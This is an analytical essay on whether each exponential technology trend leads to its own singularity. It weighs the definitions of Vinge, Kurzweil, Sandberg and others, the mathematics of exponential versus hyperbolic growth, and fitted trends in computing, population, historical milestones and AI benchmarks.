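# Does each exponential technology trend lead to its own singularity?

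## What does it mean to say that each exponential trend has its own singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technical progress becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that past experience no longer helps people predict the future. Writers on the subject usually expect one singularity, and most of them connect it with machines more intelligent than people. Many technologies, most famously computer chips, have improved by a roughly constant percentage per year for decades. On a less familiar view, each of these exponential trends will reach its own singularity, at its own date, after which progress in that field will abruptly speed up.

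### Exponential growth and doubling time

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year reaches 110 after one year, 121 after two and 133.1 after three. The yearly gain rises because the same 10% applies to a larger base. The quantity doubles about every 7.3 years, reaching 200, then 400, then 800. For a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). It does not depend on the starting value, so the tenth doubling takes as long as the first, even though it adds 512 times as much. If the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, the growth is superexponential.

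Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to growth of about 41% a year. Exponentially falling prices can be described the same way, with a halving time instead of a doubling time.

### The argument, reconstructed

No single text seems to set out the full argument for many singularities, so the version below is a reconstruction from published versions that come close to it.

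1. Many technologies improve exponentially.
2. Every exponential trend has a breaking point, at which ordinary progress gives way to abruptly faster progress.
3. The breaking points of different trends fall at different dates.
4. Therefore there will be several technological singularities.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that passing a breaking point amounts to a singularity, which is a matter of definition, and that breaks at two dates make two singularities. Breaks at different dates could belong to one singularity, just as a war can open on different fronts in different months and still be one war. It is also doubtful whether an exponential curve has a breaking point, which premise 2 requires. Even someone who accepts all three premises cannot yet say how many singularities to expect.

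The closest published argument to this one comes from Singularity University, which DW's *Hyping the future* describes as selling short courses to corporate managers and also acting as a business incubator. It starts from something like premise 1, since according to DW it holds that several major technologies keep doubling in capability every couple of years, as computers have done under Moore's law. Singularity's *Leading Through the 6Ds* also includes something like premise 2. It describes a long, gradual "Deceptive" phase of exponential growth and then a "Disruptive" phase, which it compares to a rocket ride.

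In *The Singularity*, the futurist David Wood (2023) reports that Singularity University uses "singularity" more or less as a synonym for the rapid disruption that occurs when a new technology becomes more useful than the old one. His example is digital photography overtaking film. The new technology disappoints its enthusiasts for years, then improves so fast that everybody else asks why nobody warned them. This is Wood's account of the usage, not an official definition. He contrasts such "singularities in particular areas of life" with a disruption of all areas at once. A longer treatment, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, uses a lower-case "s" for the disruption of a single area.

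The photography example supports premise 2 less than it first appears to. The market for cameras changed abruptly, but digital sensors could have improved by the same percentage every year, before and after they overtook film. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, calls the general case "linear takeover", in which one form of growth outpaces another and can produce a singular event without any acceleration. He illustrates it with a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises from a very low level along a straight line. Observers hardly notice differences far below the human level, so they see nothing for a long time and then a sudden leap through the narrow human range. Since steady growth can surprise observers in this way, their surprise is no evidence that the underlying trend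 has changed. The Singularity University usage therefore yields many singularities only if "abruptly faster progress" refers to a technology's effects, not its measured rate of improvement.

### Counting by area of life

Two other authors have put forward lists of several singularities, though neither makes the list by going through trends.

Calum Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, argued that the next few decades may bring two singularities. One is the familiar technological singularity, in which the first artificial general intelligence (a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) becomes a superintelligence, and change becomes too great and too fast for unaugmented humans to comprehend. Well before that, he expects an economic singularity, in which automation leaves most people unemployable. He thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not be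 enough, and that society would need a new form of economy. He finds it very hard to see what that economy would be or how to reach it without turmoil, and he uses the word "singularity" because what comes afterwards is so hard to foresee.

Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI company Satalia and speaks at Singularity University, described six singularities in *Superintelligence and the Six Singularities*, an August 2024 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast. He had come across the technological, economic and environmental singularities and noticed that all three adjectives occur in PESTLE, a business-school checklist of political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors, so he asked whether the other letters had singularities too. He describes each singularity as a point in time that "we can't see beyond". The political singularity, on his account, is the point at which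 people either can or cannot establish what is true. At the environmental singularity, humanity either loses control of its ecosystem or gains complete control of it. The legal singularity comes when surveillance is everywhere, the social singularity when medicine cures death, the technological singularity when a machine is a million times smarter than people, and the economic singularity when most labour is automated. By January 2026, when AI Magazine (2026) interviewed him, he had moved to the longer checklist STEEPLE and added a seventh, the ethical singularity, at which machines gain consciousness and deserve moral consideration.

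Hulme's six singularities came from a business checklist, and a checklist with one more letter gave seven. Their number is therefore no evidence of how many technologies will reach a singularity, though the events themselves may still be important and likely. The events also do not correspond one to one with technologies. Both of Chace's singularities come from artificial intelligence, at two stages of its development. The item on Hulme's list closest to a singularity of one particular field is the social one, which concerns the medicine of ageing. It is called the "Methuselarity", a name that Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of longevity research, credits to his friend Paul Hynek.

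### What the word has meant

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled their conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's summary contains nothing about intelligent machines. Later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words.

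I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

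The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) drew on both in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. By that standard, the replacement of film by digital photography is not a singularity, and a hundred similar changes would not be one either.

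Sandberg surveyed the literature and found nine meanings of "singularity". He complained that many authors mix them and pointed out that Vinge's essay uses several. The first two columns below paraphrase his list. Sandberg does not give the counts in the third column, which are inferred from his definitions.

| Meaning | What happens | How many there could be |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No definite number, since this is a process without a date |
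| Self-improving technology | Better technology allows faster development of still better technology | One for each technology that speeds up its own progress |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | One, unless the first explosion stalls and another starts later |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | One |
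| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | One if the horizon covers everything, several if each covers one area of life |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation replaces the old | Many |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity and interconnection lead to a crisis, after which the dynamics must differ | Many |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | One for each S-curve |
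| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity at a finite date | None from exponential growth alone |

Superintelligence can appear for the first time only once, even if better superintelligences follow. Vinge lists four routes to his Singularity: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. These are at least four lines of technical progress, but he expects one event, from whichever gets there first. Chace, by contrast, describes two singularities from one technology, so a rule of one singularity per trend cannot fit both accounts.

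If a singularity is a phase transition, by contrast, there has been more than one. Sandberg's examples include metasystem transitions, in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms and organisms formed societies. Biology has been through several of these. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who divides economic history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own roughly constant growth rate, with rapid shifts between them. Sandberg calls this model unique in predicting multiple *past* singularities. But Hanson's shifts transformed whole economies, so they don't directly support the idea that each technology has its own singularity.

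If the first singularity is a prediction horizon that hides everything after it, nobody today can know how many more will follow. A list such as Hulme's avoids this problem only if each horizon is partial, so that people who couldn't predict their economy could still predict their medicine, for example. Surveillance might create a partial horizon, but it is hard to believe that a machine a million times smarter than people would create only a partial one.

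Trends that follow an S-curve look exponential at first and then level off at a ceiling. Every such trend is guaranteed a singularity only if the word means the curve's inflexion point. A standard S-curve has exactly one inflexion point, but growth starts to slow there, which weakens the argument. The argument works best if a singularity means technology that improves itself, because each field could then have its own singularity, and each would involve faster progress. But the number of singularities would then depend on how many technologies speed up their own improvement, and there is no reason to assume that this equals the number that improve exponentially.

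### A rule for counting

A simple rule is to count two singularities as distinct, rather than as two stages of one, if each could happen without the other or if a period of steady growth separates them. Growth is steady when the doubling time reaches a new value and stays there.

Both halves of the rule are necessary. Ubiquitous surveillance and a cure for ageing could each arrive without the other, so they would count as two singularities even if they came in the same year. Industry could hardly have arisen without farming, but they count as two transitions in Hanson's history because a long era of steady growth separated them. Chace's economic and technological singularities are a less clear case. Mass unemployment could come without superintelligence, but superintelligence would hardly leave the labour market unchanged, so they count as two only if growth settles down in between. Chace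 places the economic singularity well before the technological one but does not say whether growth would settle down between them.

Suppose a sudden advance in computing causes a sudden advance in drug discovery eight months later, and drug discovery would otherwise have continued at its old pace. Two exponential trends have broken at different dates, as the premises require, but under the rule this is one singularity.

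## Does an exponential curve contain a breaking point?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the idea that exponential growth has a critical stage, which he calls the knee. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that growth starts almost unnoticeably, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". Amit Patel (amitp, 2005) quoted this passage on his blog and objected that exponential curves do not have knees.

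### Why the knee moves

The formula for an exponential shows that Patel was right. It is x(t) = x₀·exp(k·t), where x₀ is the starting value and exp(y) means 2.718… raised to the power y. The slope is k·x, so the slope divided by the height is always k. Moving forward by s years multiplies every value by the same factor, exp(k·s). A chart of the first twenty years therefore has exactly the same shape as a chart of the next twenty, if each vertical axis is scaled to fit its own data.

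The knee that people see in an exponential curve depends on the scale of the graph, not on the technology. If we define the knee as the point where the drawn curve bends most sharply, it falls where the drawn slope is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold makes the curve ten times as steep everywhere, so the knee moves to an earlier date. For Moore's law, with its two-year doubling time, it moves by 6.6 years. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) plots one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

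Patel called exponentials "scale-free", but a commenter on his post correctly pointed out that an exponential has a built-in scale, its doubling time (or any similar time constant). The doubling time is a duration, though, so it doesn't identify a date that could be the curve's knee, or breaking point.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly took this point further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. On a chart with linear axes, an exponential seems to rise almost vertically at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. So the singularity looks near to anyone who draws the chart, in any year. Kelly later added pictures by Philip Winston, in which a curve that looks almost vertical at year 30 looks almost flat there once the chart is extended to year 40. With a two-year doubling time, the quantity grows 32-fold in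 those ten extra years, so the old top of the chart ends up at 3% of the new height.

Kelly's other argument is weaker. He took Kurzweil's chart of major events in biological and human history, which has logarithmic scales on both axes, and claimed that any such chart shows a singularity at the date it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have found a singularity in 1800. But an exponential is a straight line only when the vertical axis alone is logarithmic, so this chart does not show exponential growth. And on a logarithmic axis of time before the present, the present is infinitely far away, so Kurzweil was right to call extending the line to the present "utterly invalid". Kelly's Franklin example is still a useful reminder that whoever draws such a chart also chooses its time zero.

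Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded the main point, agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said he had never meant a point of infinite growth. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see. In his view, smooth growth can still be explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". His example is the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along an identical-looking curve, and the consequences were far greater.

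An exponential curve can give the date of a breaking point only if something outside the curve fixes the level at which the technology becomes transformative, as a black hole's mass fixes the position of its event horizon. The growth rate can't fix that level, and any uncertainty about the level becomes uncertainty about the date. Kurzweil's estimates of the computation needed to recreate the regions of the human brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years at a two-year doubling time.

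His date for the Singularity also depends on a chosen level. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings and a millionfold increase is twenty, and nothing in the curve favors one over the other. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the same metaphor with a very different date. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in an essay that thezvi discusses in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

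### Four laws of growth

If the exponential has no special date, another growth law might. Four laws come up repeatedly in this debate, and they can look similar over a short period.

| Law | Growth equation | Solution | Doubling time | Special date in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = k·x | x₀·exp(k·t) | Constant | None |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/M) | M / (1 + exp(−a·(t − t₀))) | Lengthens; no doubling is possible above half the ceiling M | The midpoint t₀, after which yearly gains shrink |
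| Double exponential | dx/dt = x·(1 + ln x) | exp(exp(t) − 1), starting from x = 1 | Shrinks but never reaches zero | None at which x becomes infinite |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), with e above 0 | x₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/e) | Shrinks to zero | T, when x becomes infinite |

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that all natural growth is logistic, and that an apparent exponential is just the early part of an S-curve, where the two are hard to tell apart. When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by p/(1 − p). The excess is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 15% at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% at half. Modis takes the 15% excess as the point where nobody could still confuse the two curves.

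He then redefines the knee as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He argues that this cannot happen until the trend reaches about 10% of its ceiling, and concludes from his examples that at most a fourteenfold increase remains after the knee, which is too little for a singularity.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Nobody expects a physical quantity to grow exponentially for ever, and Kurzweil accepts that his trends will level off, though only after the Singularity. But a technology's effect on society depends on what it can do, which may have little to do with how close it is to its ceiling. If the ceiling is high enough, a technology could transform the world after reaching only a millionth of it. Modis's percentages also depend on where he puts the knee. In the 2006 article he put the knee of world population at 28% of the ceiling if the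 population explosion began around 1950, and at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century. So the S-curve objection is a good reason to expect each trend to end, but we can't use it to predict when that will be or what will happen first.

The last two laws are both superexponential, but only one of them reaches infinity. Sandberg shows that the difference can be small. If growth follows x·(1 + ln x), as in the table, *x* stays finite at every date. If we square the logarithm, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which reaches infinity at t = π/2, or about 1.57 time units from the start. The computer scientist Ed Felten argues in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that falls to zero, which superexponential growth doesn't guarantee. Felten also thinks that virtually nothing grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher,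 disputed this in a comment, pointing out that the growth rate of the world's population had once risen from 0.001% a year to 1%.

### The date of infinity

For hyperbolic growth we can work out the date exactly. Start from

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

where *e* is an ordinary number that measures how strongly the size of *x* raises its own growth rate (it is not the base of natural logarithms). Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from the starting value x₀ gives

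(x₀^(−e) − x^(−e)) / e = k·t

As *x* grows without limit, x^(−e) shrinks to zero. What remains is the time at which *x* becomes infinite:

T = 1 / (e·k·x₀^e)

With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.3466 per year, the quantity initially grows as fast as an exponential with a two-year doubling time.

| e | First doubling takes | Each later doubling | Size after two years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | Takes just as long | 2.0 | Never |
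| 0.1 | 1.9 years | Is 6.7% shorter than the one before | 2.1 | 28.9 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | Takes half as long as the one before | 3.3 | 2.9 years |

The bottom row shows how the quantity can become infinite so soon. The doublings take 1.44 years, then 0.72, then 0.36 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 2.9 years. With e = 0.1, the difference from ordinary exponential growth is easy to miss at first. The quantity is 6.7 times its starting size after five years, against 5.7 times for the exponential, and about 135,000 times after twenty years, against 1,024.

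Unlike the knee, the date *T* also doesn't depend on the scale of the chart or the date of the calculation. The product k·x₀^e is the growth rate at the start, so the time left is always 1/(*e* × the current growth rate). Someone who repeats the calculation ten years later will find a higher growth rate and a shorter wait, but the same *T*.

An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, though it is easy to mistake for a curve of this kind because it also grows faster and faster. A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every two years gains its next 100 in 2 years, the 100 after that in 1.2 years and the one after that in 0.8. These intervals shrink, but their sum grows without limit. In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess finds absurdity in Kurzweil's statement that progress will double in fourteen years and then again in seven. If the intervals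 kept halving for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, since 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28. That timetable would be hyperbolic, and no exponential trend implies it.

### What an infinite value means

No real quantity will become infinite at time *T*, so the formula must fail by then. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, by the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), describes how physicists treat such results. In an early model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculations showed that the electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would be infinitely strong. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut applies the lesson to technological singularities, but his main example, Moore's law, fits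 it badly because it describes exponential growth. An exponential formula can also stop being valid, but it never produces an infinite value at a finite time, so it contains no comparable sign that it must fail.

In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) interpret a finite-time singularity more positively, as a sign of a coming regime change in which different dynamics replace the old ones. They criticise Kurzweil for deriving hyperbolic formulas in the appendix to his book and then dismissing them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. If infinity only marks the point past which the formula no longer applies, it gives no reason to reject the formula for earlier dates. Sandberg agrees, and notes that theories of gravity remain useful although they contain singularities.

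For example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that their equation has the form above with *e* close to 1. Time reported when the article came out that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would become infinite. With the constants in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the formula gives 179 billion people one year before the predicted date, when the true number was about 8 billion.

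The formula had stopped holding long before then. The growth rate of world population peaked around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette. They compare the slowdown to a coin spinning on a table. In theory the coin rotates infinitely many times in a finite time, but friction takes over shortly before the end, and the coin still comes to rest. They argue that population growth can likewise fall short of infinity and still enter a new regime. *T* is therefore only the latest date at which the regime can change, and population growth began to slow more than fifty years earlier. The change was a slowdown, so even a genuine finite-time singularity in a formula doesn't guarantee abruptly faster progress.

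### Crossing a threshold

A smooth exponential can still produce an abrupt event when it reaches a fixed limit, as a commenter on amitp's post illustrates with an old puzzle. A patch of water lilies doubles in size every day and will cover a pond on day 30, killing everything else in the water. On day 29 it covers only half. The growth rate does not change on day 30. The size of the pond determines the critical day, which would be day 31 in a pond twice as large.

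Sandberg's "linear takeover", in which a machine's ability rises steadily past a fixed human level, has the same structure. If the machine's ability is a + b·t and the human level is *H*, the machine reaches *H* at t = (H − a)/b. An exponential trend x₀·e^(kt) reaches it at t = ln(H/x₀)/k. In both formulas, *H* has to be set independently of the trend.

Such a crossing can do far more than surprise onlookers. Sandberg describes an economic model by Robin Hanson in which the price of machines that can replace workers falls steadily. At first these machines cost too much, and firms buy only computers that help their staff. Once the price is low enough, firms begin to replace people, and the economy's growth rate rises at least tenfold, so output doubles within months. Hanson found that the transition could take a few years. His model does not assume that technical progress speeds up; the economy's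 growth law changes while computer prices keep falling as before.

The narrower the threshold, the more abrupt the event. If every firm were willing to buy the machines at the same price, the switch could come almost at once. If the prices firms were willing to pay differed by a factor of 100, a machine price that halved every two years would take about 13 years to fall through the whole range, and few people would call that a break.

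An exponential curve has no breaking point in itself. A trend can have one if the curve crosses a threshold that matters, but a technology may cross several such thresholds or none, so there is no reason to expect exactly one per trend. A trend can also have a breaking point if its growth law changes. Something would have to raise the growth rate, and decades of constant doubling times are no evidence that anything will.

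## Do measured trends point to separate singularity dates?

A constant doubling time, however short, does not give a trend its own singularity date. In research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Naik (2014) lists doubling times for 1986 to 2007 of 18 months for general-purpose computing capacity, 34 months for communication capacity and 40 months for storage capacity. At those rates, computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold in 21 years and storage capacity about 80-fold.

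A technology trend would have a singularity date only if its doubling time shrank to zero. Researchers have looked for this pattern in information technology, world population, lists of historical milestones and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

### Six trends, six dates

The most careful attempt to answer this question is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses data from Koh and Magee, who had traced three functions through many generations of machines. Storage runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, transmission from single cables through coaxial cables to optical ones, and computing from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each function has one series for performance and one that takes cost into account, and five of the six series reach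 back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only machines that set a new record.

Koh and Magee had drawn a straight line through the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate. When Nagy and colleagues examined the gaps between the data and those lines, they found that the trends were not straight and that neighbouring errors were not independent. They therefore fitted a more flexible formula:

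y(t) = (1 + λ·(α + β·t))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the level and the speed, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives slower growth, and a negative λ gives hyperbolic growth. Differentiating gives dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), so −λ equals the *e* in the hyperbolic growth law. The model also allows errors close together in time to be correlated. Otherwise, a run of records above the line would look like strong evidence of a bend when it might come from a single lucky design and its descendants.

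In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so the test rejects exponential growth for each. In the formula, the doubling time falls linearly, with slope λ·ln 2, and reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. Each series therefore has its own singularity year, which is as close as anyone has come to measuring what the argument for many singularities claims.

The predicted years are of little use. Nagy and colleagues judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". The time left is a technology's current doubling time divided by *e*·ln 2, so a small change in *e* moves the date a long way. These invented values illustrate the effect for a technology that now doubles every two years.

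| e | The doubling time falls each year by | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 days | 58 years |
| 0.1 | 25 days | 29 years |
| 0.2 | 51 days | 14 years |

As *e* approaches zero, the singularity date moves further into the future without limit. Even when a century of data shows convincingly that *e* is not zero, the singularity year can still be uncertain by decades.

A second reason for caution is that the formula can produce faster-than-exponential growth only through a finite-time singularity. Any series that Nagy and colleagues found to be superexponential was therefore bound to receive its own singularity year. They knew this and tried other formulas, which are more informative than the years.

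Their appendix offers a possible mechanism for the hyperbola. Suppose an innovation needs many independent steps and arrives when the slowest of them is complete. Its arrival time then usually follows one of three standard probability distributions for extreme values. With some further assumptions about how cost depends on the probability of arrival, one distribution leads to hyperbolic growth, one to exponential growth and one to slower growth. Growth is hyperbolic when the innovation has a latest possible arrival date, and the singularity falls on that date. The mechanism is therefore compatible with a singularity but does not predict one, because the latest date is itself an assumption.

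### One break or steady acceleration?

Nagy and colleagues compared four curves, including a two-piece exponential, which grows at one constant rate up to some year and at another afterwards. Extra parameters make it easier to fit the data closely, so they scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures closeness of fit and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

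| Curve | Parameters | Result against the hyperbola | Future date at which it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Significantly worse in all six series | None |
| Hyperbola | 5 | | One for each series |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse in four of six | None |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | Better in five of six | None |

The exception in the last row is bandwidth without regard to cost. The margins were too small to rank the three superexponential curves firmly. These curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely after it. The evidence against a single exponential is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any singularity date.

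The two-piece curve has something like a breaking point, but it lies in the past, with constant growth ever since. Nagy and colleagues declined to interpret the fitted break years as technological revolutions, and they noted that anyone who allows two trends has no reason to exclude a third. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell "any choice of stories" by choosing the segments.

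Two histories of computing support his view. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, then average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The doubling time therefore fell from about 30 years to 19 months. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, reported that the computing power $1,000 could buy rose a thousandfold over manual calculation between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and by the 1990s a thousandfold every ten years. Its doubling time therefore fell from roughly four years to two, and then to one. Nordhaus's figures suggest a single break and Moravec's a steady acceleration, largely because the two differ on how fast mechanical calculators were improving before 1940.

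### What happened after the data ended

Later measurements are a better test than another fit to the same records. If Moravec's sequence had continued, the doubling time for computing per dollar would soon have dropped below a year.

Two analyses of computing per dollar disagree about whether growth has slowed, but neither shows the acceleration that a hyperbola requires. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found an average tenfold gain every four years over the preceding quarter-century, a doubling time of about 14 months. Over the last six to eight years of that period, however, the rate slowed to a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of three to five years. In the post *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser extended Koh and Magee's series for computing per dollar with newer processors and found that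 it was still exponential. The two results rest on different measures of performance, which may explain the disagreement.

Rieber and Muehlhauser found clearer breaks in other trends. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising. The capacity per chip of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had doubled every 18 months for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled just once. Hard-drive prices had fallen exponentially for about thirty years until floods in Thailand wrecked several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a time and stayed comparatively flat.

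Measured trends do break at separate dates, as the argument for many singularities requires, but all of these breaks were slowdowns. One came from a flood, which curve fitting could not have predicted.

Believers in acceleration can reply that a new kind of computer will eventually return the trend to its old curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* considers this possibility. It extrapolates from 2023 to 2030 and finds that computing would become roughly ten times cheaper if growth is exponential and closer to a thousand times cheaper if it is superexponential. Later data can settle the disagreement, since the two projections differ by a factor of about a hundred within seven years.

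### Population and historical milestones

The 1960 population formula of von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, with its singularity on 13 November 2026, drew on a far longer historical record than any of the technology series. World population was about 3 billion when they published it and is a little over 8 billion in 2026. According to Nagy and colleagues, von Foerster and his co-authors expected the outcome to be people crushed to death by the density of the crowd, rather than an infinite population. Population left the curve mainly because fertility fell.

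The growth rate had been falling since about 1970, but population dropped below the formula's curve only in the 1990s. The formula gives about 5 billion people for 1990, when the real number was 5.3 billion. It gives nearly 7 billion for 2000, against a real 6.1 billion, and about 11 billion for 2010, against 7 billion. For more than twenty years after the growth rate turned, anyone comparing the formula with total population would have found it accurate or slightly low. Growth rates reveal a change of regime much sooner than totals do, though they are also noisier.

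Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian, obtained another exact-looking singularity date, 2029, by refitting a series of historical milestones that Kurzweil had used. Such data yield a finite date whenever each interval between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before.

People choose the milestones with hindsight, which can make events appear to accelerate. Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate, but that an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age. The density of listed events will then follow a hyperbola, and the fitted singularity will fall on the day the list was compiled. Real lists are less biased than this, but a shortage of Stone Age events on them is poor evidence that little happened then.

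Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar material. About twenty years earlier, he had measured the growth of complexity in the universe using 28 milestones, which advocates of the singularity had used to argue for runaway growth. If growth were runaway, five more milestones should have occurred by 2024, but he saw none. Elsewhere, he calculated that the same pattern would put more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. He prefers an S-curve that is steepest now, with the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

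The missing milestones do count against the runaway curve, but hindsight also affects which milestones seem to be missing. Nobody can yet know whether something from the past twenty years, such as the arrival of large language models, will look as important in a century as the older entries on the list. Modis's own dates have the same problem. If nothing much happens in 2033, that will count against his S-curve, unless people recognise the milestone only later.

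### Fits to progress in AI

Artificial intelligence has shorter records but faster growth, so a hyperbolic trend should be detectable sooner. Cam Pedersen's February 2026 post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is half-joking, but its calculation is serious. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola of the form k/(T − t) + c to each of five measures: scores on MMLU (a broad examination for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour.

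Pedersen first gave all five series a common singularity date *T*, with a separate scale and offset for each. The best common date was infinitely far away, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Any finite date from the search would only have been the latest one he had allowed it to try. He then examined each series separately, looking for a date that gave a better fit than earlier or later ones. Only the count of papers on emergence had such a date, in 2034. Without that series, the best date was again at the edge of the search range. Pedersen corrected three MMLU scores after a reader found errors in them, and the date did not change.

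Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while people were getting excited at an accelerating rate. The claim about people fairly describes his one curved series, though one series in five might curve by chance. The claim about machines goes too far. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Examination scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100%, so they could hardly curve towards infinity even if the machines improved explosively. The code series also had only two data points, and a hyperbola with two free parameters can fit any two points exactly.

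A more suitable measure, with no ceiling in principle, is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, a hyperbolic curve seemed to fit METR's horizons much better than an exponential. The formula was H = C/(T − t)^q, where *q* is 1/*e*, so a larger *q* means growth closer to an exponential. With *q* = 1 the horizon would become infinite in November 2025, with *q* = 2 in May 2026, and with *q* = 3 on 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's doomsday date.

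The comparison was unfair to the exponential. The hyperbola was fitted to the horizons themselves, which makes the largest values matter most, but the exponential was fitted to their logarithms, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Both curves were then scored on the original scale. When both were also fitted on that scale, the total squared error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with *q* = 2 (0.209 in another run). The exponential also fit better on the logarithmic scale. The hyperbolic fit's author accepted the correction.

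The original fit also gave reason to doubt the early dates. Its error kept falling as *q* rose, until *q* reached 40, so the best hyperbola was nearly an exponential. A hyperbola with *q* = 40 that was growing as fast as the corrected exponential, which doubles about every four and a half months, would be more than twenty years from infinity. The early dates came from restricting *q* to small values, on the grounds that such exponents are common in physics.

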